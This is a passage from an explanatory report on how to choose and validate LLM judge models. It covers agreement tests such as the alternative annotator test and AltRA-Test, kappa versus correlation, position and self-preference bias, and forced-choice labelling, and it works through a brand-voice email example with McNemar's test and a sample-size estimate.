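A judge is an even poorer guide to the quality of a system it helped to build. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* compares using such a judge to running a search test that defines the relevant documents as the top 20 results from one search method. That method would get a perfect score however bad its results were. The preference training in the SOS-Bench study is partly circular in the same way, because GPT-4 supplied the preferences in the training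 data and a version of GPT-4 was also Arena-Hard-Auto's standard judge. Some of the rise in the judge's scores may have come from the models learning to match GPT-4's preferences.

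## How evaluators choose a judge model

Many evaluators apparently don't test a judge on their own material before relying on it. There seems to be no survey of how companies or research groups choose judges, so the evidence comes from papers that review or describe particular evaluations. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) observe that many studies never explicitly measure how well the model's labels match people's. Other studies check against very little data. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe a single human rating per item as current practice, and cite 18 papers that assume each item has one correct label.

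Some evaluators check their judge model only after a problem appears. In *Judging judges*, the software company DataRobot describes switching to open models that it hosted itself. Accuracy seemed to jump, but when the company looked at how its LLM judges were grading, it found that they could mark wrong answers as correct if the answers sounded confident. It then built a human-labelled dataset to compare judge configurations.

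### Borrowing a figure from another task

Evaluators often justify using a judge by citing the MT-Bench finding that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. Two papers from 2026 cite it for work on style, but two examples can't show how widespread the practice is.

Arefin and Hammad (2026), in *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, studied how well a model can imitate someone on Twitter. Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrased tweets for 250 users after reading each user's earlier tweets. Two judges from other companies, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared the results with human-written versions. Arefin and Hammad also cited the 2023 figure, measured how often the judges agreed with each other, and ran a small study with human raters, which found the same pattern.

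The judges preferred Claude's version 49.7% of the time when Claude had seen the user's real tweets, and 13.0% when it had seen a version without slang and personal details. Arefin and Hammad conclude from the first figure that the imitations are nearly indistinguishable from human writing. But judges that could not recognise the user's style would also score near 50%. The second figure shows that the judges can detect when a tweet has lost its slang, a much broader difference than that between a writer and a good imitation. Testing the judges on pairs of real tweets, one by the user and one by somebody else, would show whether they can detect the finer difference. Arefin and Hammad also cite a study by Dong and colleagues that is more relevant than MT-Bench. It found low and inconsistent agreement when judges predicted individual people's preferences, except where the judge reported high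 confidence.

In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) use LLM judges to assess how far a model's text takes over an author's style and storytelling, as EU copyright law understands them. Their system splits concepts such as narrative voice into smaller comparisons, and the judge rates each on a five-level scale. They cite the 2023 MT-Bench figure as agreement on "multi-dimensional" evaluation, although the benchmark's raters gave a single overall vote. They also cite work in which GPT models found fallacies and missing premises in legal arguments, with F1 scores of 0.68 to 0.74, but that is a different skill from comparing prose.

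Scharrenberg and Sun rely heavily on careful prompts with legal definitions, narrow questions and fixed answer formats. These prompts make a verdict easier to audit but don't guarantee that it is correct. Scharrenberg and Sun acknowledge that legal experts have yet to validate the link between the paper's scores and actual infringement.

### Can the judge replace one of the raters?

Calderon and colleagues propose a test that gives a yes or no answer, the alternative annotator test. It asks whether a judge matches a group of people about as well as one of its own members does:

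1. At least three people and the judge label the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The evaluator leaves one person out and compares two numbers for each item: the share of the remaining people who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the person left out.
3. The judge's score, ρ_judge, is the share of items on which it does at least as well as that person. The person's score, ρ_person, is the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
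4. A t-test checks whether ρ_judge > ρ_person − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper.
5. The evaluator repeats this for each person and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

The recommended ε is 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The choice can decide the outcome. Suppose three editors label 100 pairs of emails. With the first editor left out, the judge matches the other two better on 12 pairs, the editor matches them better on 18, and they do equally well on 70. Then ρ_judge = 0.82 and ρ_editor = 0.88, and the test statistic is

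t = (0.88 − 0.82 − ε) / 0.055

With ε = 0.2, t is −2.6 (p ≈ 0.006) and the judge wins against this editor. With ε = 0.1, t is −0.7 (p ≈ 0.23) and it doesn't. A pass therefore means the judge is good enough for its price. In this example, the editor still agreed more closely with the other editors than the judge did.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. None passed on MT-Bench with a plain prompt, even though GPT-4o matched the majority label 68% of the time. MT-Bench may be a poor fit for the test, because on average only about two of the three experts labeled each item. Leaving one expert out usually left only one other to compare with, and Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators because two give no consensus.

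The test can also pass a judge that barely distinguishes good outputs from bad ones. In one dataset of article summaries, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B passed on that criterion, apparently because it also gave mostly top scores. A company whose drafts nearly all fit its brand would have the same problem. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

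In their experiments, adding four labelled examples to the prompt improved nearly every judge, while asking for step-by-step reasoning made results worse in 45% of cases.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removed the requirement that the same three people label every item, which few companies can meet. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the judge's label, and measures how much agreement within the panel changes. By default, disagreement may grow by up to a tenth. For example, if the human panel has a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall to 0.56 when the judge is included. The judge passes if it stays within this margin in at least 95% of the samples.

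With a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. The number rose to 95 when each judge used its best prompt, though that figure is somewhat optimistic because the prompt was picked after seeing the results. The task mattered most, with every judge passing on a dataset of restaurant reviews and none passing on a dataset about persuasion. Judges that passed with 300 items often needed only about 100.

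One image dataset had known correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test passes the right judges. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

Both tests depend on people sharing a standard that the judge can match. When human agreement is near zero, even a judge that answers at random can pass, because it doesn't make the panel worse. Omar and colleagues recommend using their test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Five datasets in their main results fall below that, all of them about images, video or speech. Agreement on preferences between written responses reached 0.28 in one dataset. If agreement among a company's editors about its brand voice is below 0.2, the company needs a clearer brand guide before it chooses a judge.

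A judge can also pass by matching only the majority's preference. If two thirds of the editors like short emails and the rest like chatty ones, a judge that always prefers short emails may do well. Omar and colleagues suggest testing the judge against each group's preferences separately when both views matter.

### Correlation, agreement and stability

A high correlation with human scores does not make a judge interchangeable with a human rater. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge that marks every answer about 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with human scores but a kappa of only 0.45. The judge could still rank answers well, but it would fail many answers that people pass.

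One study tested 54 judges in two steps. The judges and three trained annotators scored 1,994 answers for accuracy against a reference answer. In the first step, 36 judges reached the required correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. The second step compared each remaining judge's kappa with the agreement among the annotators, which averaged 0.801. The top tier had 27 judges: 23 within one standard deviation of the human average and four above that range.

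The number of judges in the top tier, 27, depends on the cutoff. A cutoff of half a standard deviation would put 18 judges in the top tier, and one of 1.96 would put 33 there. The standard deviation itself comes from only three pairs of annotators, so a different set of annotators could change it. Newer models were not always better judges. Llama 3 70B, from 2024, had the highest correlation (0.880), while GPT-5-chat had 0.809. Han and colleagues tested only factual accuracy, so an evaluator interested in style can use the two steps but not the list of top-tier judges.

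Norman and colleagues propose a five-step minimum for anyone about to deploy a judge:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Show every pair in both orders and report how far the first position's share of wins is from 50%.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off so that it doesn't simply return stored answers.
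4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If the repeat runs agree more than 95% of the time, check that the position bias from step 2 is below 0.10.

These steps are inexpensive and would catch a judge that repeats the same biased verdict every time, but the limit in the last step is loose. If there are no ties, a judge with a lean of 0.09 passes even though at least 18% of its verdicts change when the order is swapped, so the flip rate is a better figure to report.

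A bigger gap is that a judge could complete all five steps without being tested on a single item from the evaluator's own task. None of the three benchmarks that Norman and colleagues used has reference verdicts on style, so an evaluator who needs a judge for brand voice can use the protocol to rule out an unstable one but not to identify a good one.

Google's advice from October 2026 is similar. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google recommends repeating runs to measure stability, correcting for chance when measuring agreement with human experts, and using several judges instead of one. The chance correction guards against lenient judges, which look accurate when most answers are acceptable. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project page from the National University of Singapore, reports such leniency in 14 models, which recognised valid feedback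 more than 96% of the time but were too ready to agree.

Lagonsin reports two recommendations. The first is to give each judge a single criterion, such as accuracy or tone, so that polished writing doesn't raise the scores for other criteria. In the PRIMEAPE experiments, however, asking about each criterion separately did not improve accuracy, so an evaluator should test both separate and combined prompts. The second recommendation is to run at least two different models and compare their scores. Disagreement between the models is a useful warning. It is stronger evidence than agreement, because judges from different companies often make the same mistakes.

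### Items with more than one defensible answer

All these methods can go wrong if the labelling form forces people to choose when two answers are reasonable. Suppose editors must answer yes or no to "Does this email fit our brand?" for 100 drafts. Sixty are clear, and the editors say yes to the other 40, which could reasonably go either way. A strict judge gets all the clear drafts right but says no to the other 40. A careless judge says yes to those 40 but gets 15 of the clear drafts wrong. The careless judge therefore agrees with the editors on 85 drafts, and the strict judge on only 60.

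| | Clear drafts right, of 60 | Answer on the 40 doubtful drafts | Agreement with editors | Defensible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 60 | No | 60% | 100% |
| Careless judge | 45 | Yes | 85% | 85% |

Ordinary agreement picks the careless judge. If the editors could tick every answer they considered reasonable, the strict judge would win.

Guerdan and colleagues call the ordinary format "forced choice" and the alternative a "response set". They compared five models as judges of toxic comments, using existing human labels. The labels recorded only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often a rater who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". When the assumed share was 20% or less, the judge that scored highest on the usual agreement measure was also the best at deciding which comments to block. At 30%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored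 highest, but it made the same decisions as people on 55% of comments, compared with 84% for Mistral Small, a relative loss of about 34%. A later version of the paper, with nine models and 11 rating tasks, reports a largest loss of 31%.

The size of the problem therefore depends on information that most datasets don't record. Evaluators can collect it fairly easily by adding options such as "both fit" and "neither fits", and telling people and judges alike when to use them. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with such options was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without them.

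In pairwise tests of voice, extra options such as "both" also spare the judge from picking an arbitrary winner between near-identical drafts. The evaluator has to decide in advance how to score these answers, because a small judge that answers "both" too often can appear worse than chance.

### Choosing a judge for brand voice

Suppose a company wants to compare two versions of an assistant that drafts emails to customers. One editor reads 200 pairs of drafts and marks which draft in each pair sounds more like the brand. A second editor labels the same pairs independently and agrees with the first on 72%. The company then tests two judge models against the first editor's labels. Judge A agrees with 68% of the labels and judge B with 61%.

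If each label is equally common, the editors' 72% agreement is a kappa of 0.44, so they do share a standard. Under the simple model used earlier for MT-Bench, even a judge that always picked the more popular draft would match one editor at most 83% of the time. Judge A is only four points below the second editor, a gap that could easily be due to chance with 200 pairs.

Comparing the two judges requires the individual verdicts, not just the totals:

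| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 102 | 34 |
| **A wrong** | 20 | 44 |

On 146 pairs, both judges are right or both are wrong, and these pairs don't help to separate them. McNemar's test uses only the other 54. If the judges were equally good, each should win about 27 of these. The test statistic is

χ² = (34 − 20)² / (34 + 20) = 3.63

which gives p ≈ 0.06. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from about zero to 14 points, so the 200 pairs do not settle which judge is better.

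The company can estimate how many pairs would. Let d be the share of pairs on which exactly one judge is right (0.27) and δ the difference in accuracy (0.07). For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size at the usual 5% level,

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ² ≈ 430

The company would need to label about 230 more pairs, which would take an editor eleven and a half hours at three minutes a pair.

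Collecting more labels may not be worthwhile. If A and B cost the same, the company should use A, which is more likely to be the better judge, without claiming to have proved this. More labels are worth collecting if B is much cheaper. Suppose the company runs 50,000 comparisons a month, each in both orders, with 2,000 input tokens each time. Those 200 million tokens would cost $30 at the lowest price Norman and colleagues list and $1,000 at the highest.

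The choice of pairs matters as much as their number. The pairs should come from the assistants the company wants to compare. Some should separate voice from other qualities, for example by making the better-sounding draft shorter or giving it the wrong delivery date. Otherwise a judge could score well by picking the longer or more accurate email.

Testing many prompts on the same pairs inflates the best prompt's score. Suppose ten prompts each have a true accuracy of 65%. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 70% on 200 pairs by luck. In practice their errors overlap, so the effect is smaller, but it could still be as large as the gap between A and B. The company should use some of the pairs to choose the prompt and the rest to score the judge.

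### Order, family and version

The scores of 68% and 61% come from showing each pair once, in a random order. Showing each pair again in the reverse order shows which verdicts to trust. Suppose A's verdict changes on 48 of the 200 pairs. In the first run, A would have been right on about 24 of those by chance, so it was right on about 112 of the remaining 152, or 74%. The company could accept A's stable verdicts and send the other pairs to an editor.

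Evaluators next check whether the judge belongs to the same model family as an assistant it grades. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared nine judges' scores with expert human ratings on more than 5,000 responses. Some judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, systematically gave higher scores to their own outputs and those of related models, even after the analysis allowed for real differences in quality.

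The company can use the labelled pairs to check whether family overlap between judge and assistant affects its choice. If a GPT judge prefers a GPT-based assistant's drafts more often than the editors do, the company can run a judge from another family on the same pairs to help determine whether the cause is the shared family or a feature of the drafts, such as length. Family overlap matters less when both assistants use the same underlying model, since the judge should favour both about equally.

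A test result applies to one version of a judge with one prompt. Norman and colleagues, whose figures cover only five weeks, warn that providers sometimes update hosted models without notice. Using a dated version, if the provider offers one, avoids some of these changes. The company should keep its 200 pairs private so that they don't end up in training data. It should run them again whenever the version or prompt changes, and at regular intervals in case of unannounced updates.

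Comparing total scores is not enough to show that two versions of a judge agree. A new version might score 67% where the old one scored 68%, yet give a different verdict on 50 pairs. If a company graded last month's assistant with the old version and this month's with the new one, an apparent improvement could come from the change of judge. It is safer to grade both assistants again with the same version.

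### Shortlists and alternatives to a judge

Evaluators can reasonably use public benchmark scores to shortlist judge models when the benchmark's items resemble their own. A company checking whether emails state the refund terms correctly can start with models that do well on JudgeBench or LLMBar. For brand voice, public scores are mainly useful for excluding models that often give unusable answers or change their verdicts when the responses are presented in a different order. Rankings can differ considerably between benchmarks, so trailing by a few points is not a good reason to exclude a model. Three or four candidates from different developers are enough for a test on the evaluator's own response pairs.

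Evaluators don't need a judge model for some questions because a program can answer them. Scharrenberg and Sun ask their judge to compare the vocabulary and word length of two texts, which a program can measure directly and consistently. A program can also check much of a typical brand guide, such as a maximum length, banned words, a required sign-off and a ban on exclamation marks. Evaluators can then use the judge only for questions that need interpretation.

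A vote among word counts and style embeddings is a good choice when a company has many samples by one writer and wants to know which draft is closer to them. This method roughly matched GPT-4.1 on near-identical drafts. It suits a newsletter ghostwritten for a named founder better than a brand with dozens of writers, and it needs a check for copied sentences.

Human labels can also correct a judge instead of only testing it. Guerdan and colleagues discuss a method called prediction-powered inference, which measures the judge's error on labelled items and subtracts it from the overall result. Suppose judge A prefers the new assistant in 58% of 5,000 pairs. On the 200 labelled pairs, it prefers the new assistant 60% of the time and the editors 52%. The corrected estimate is

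58% + (52% − 60%) = 50%

The apparent lead disappears, but with only 200 labels, this estimate has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the new assistant could still be somewhat better or worse. The method also treats the editors' forced choices as the truth, the assumption that Guerdan and colleagues question.

Human raters alone are the better choice when there are few comparisons to make or each mistake has serious consequences. If the company wants to compare its two assistants once, on 150 pairs of emails, labelling 200 pairs to test a judge would take longer than having the editors judge the emails themselves.
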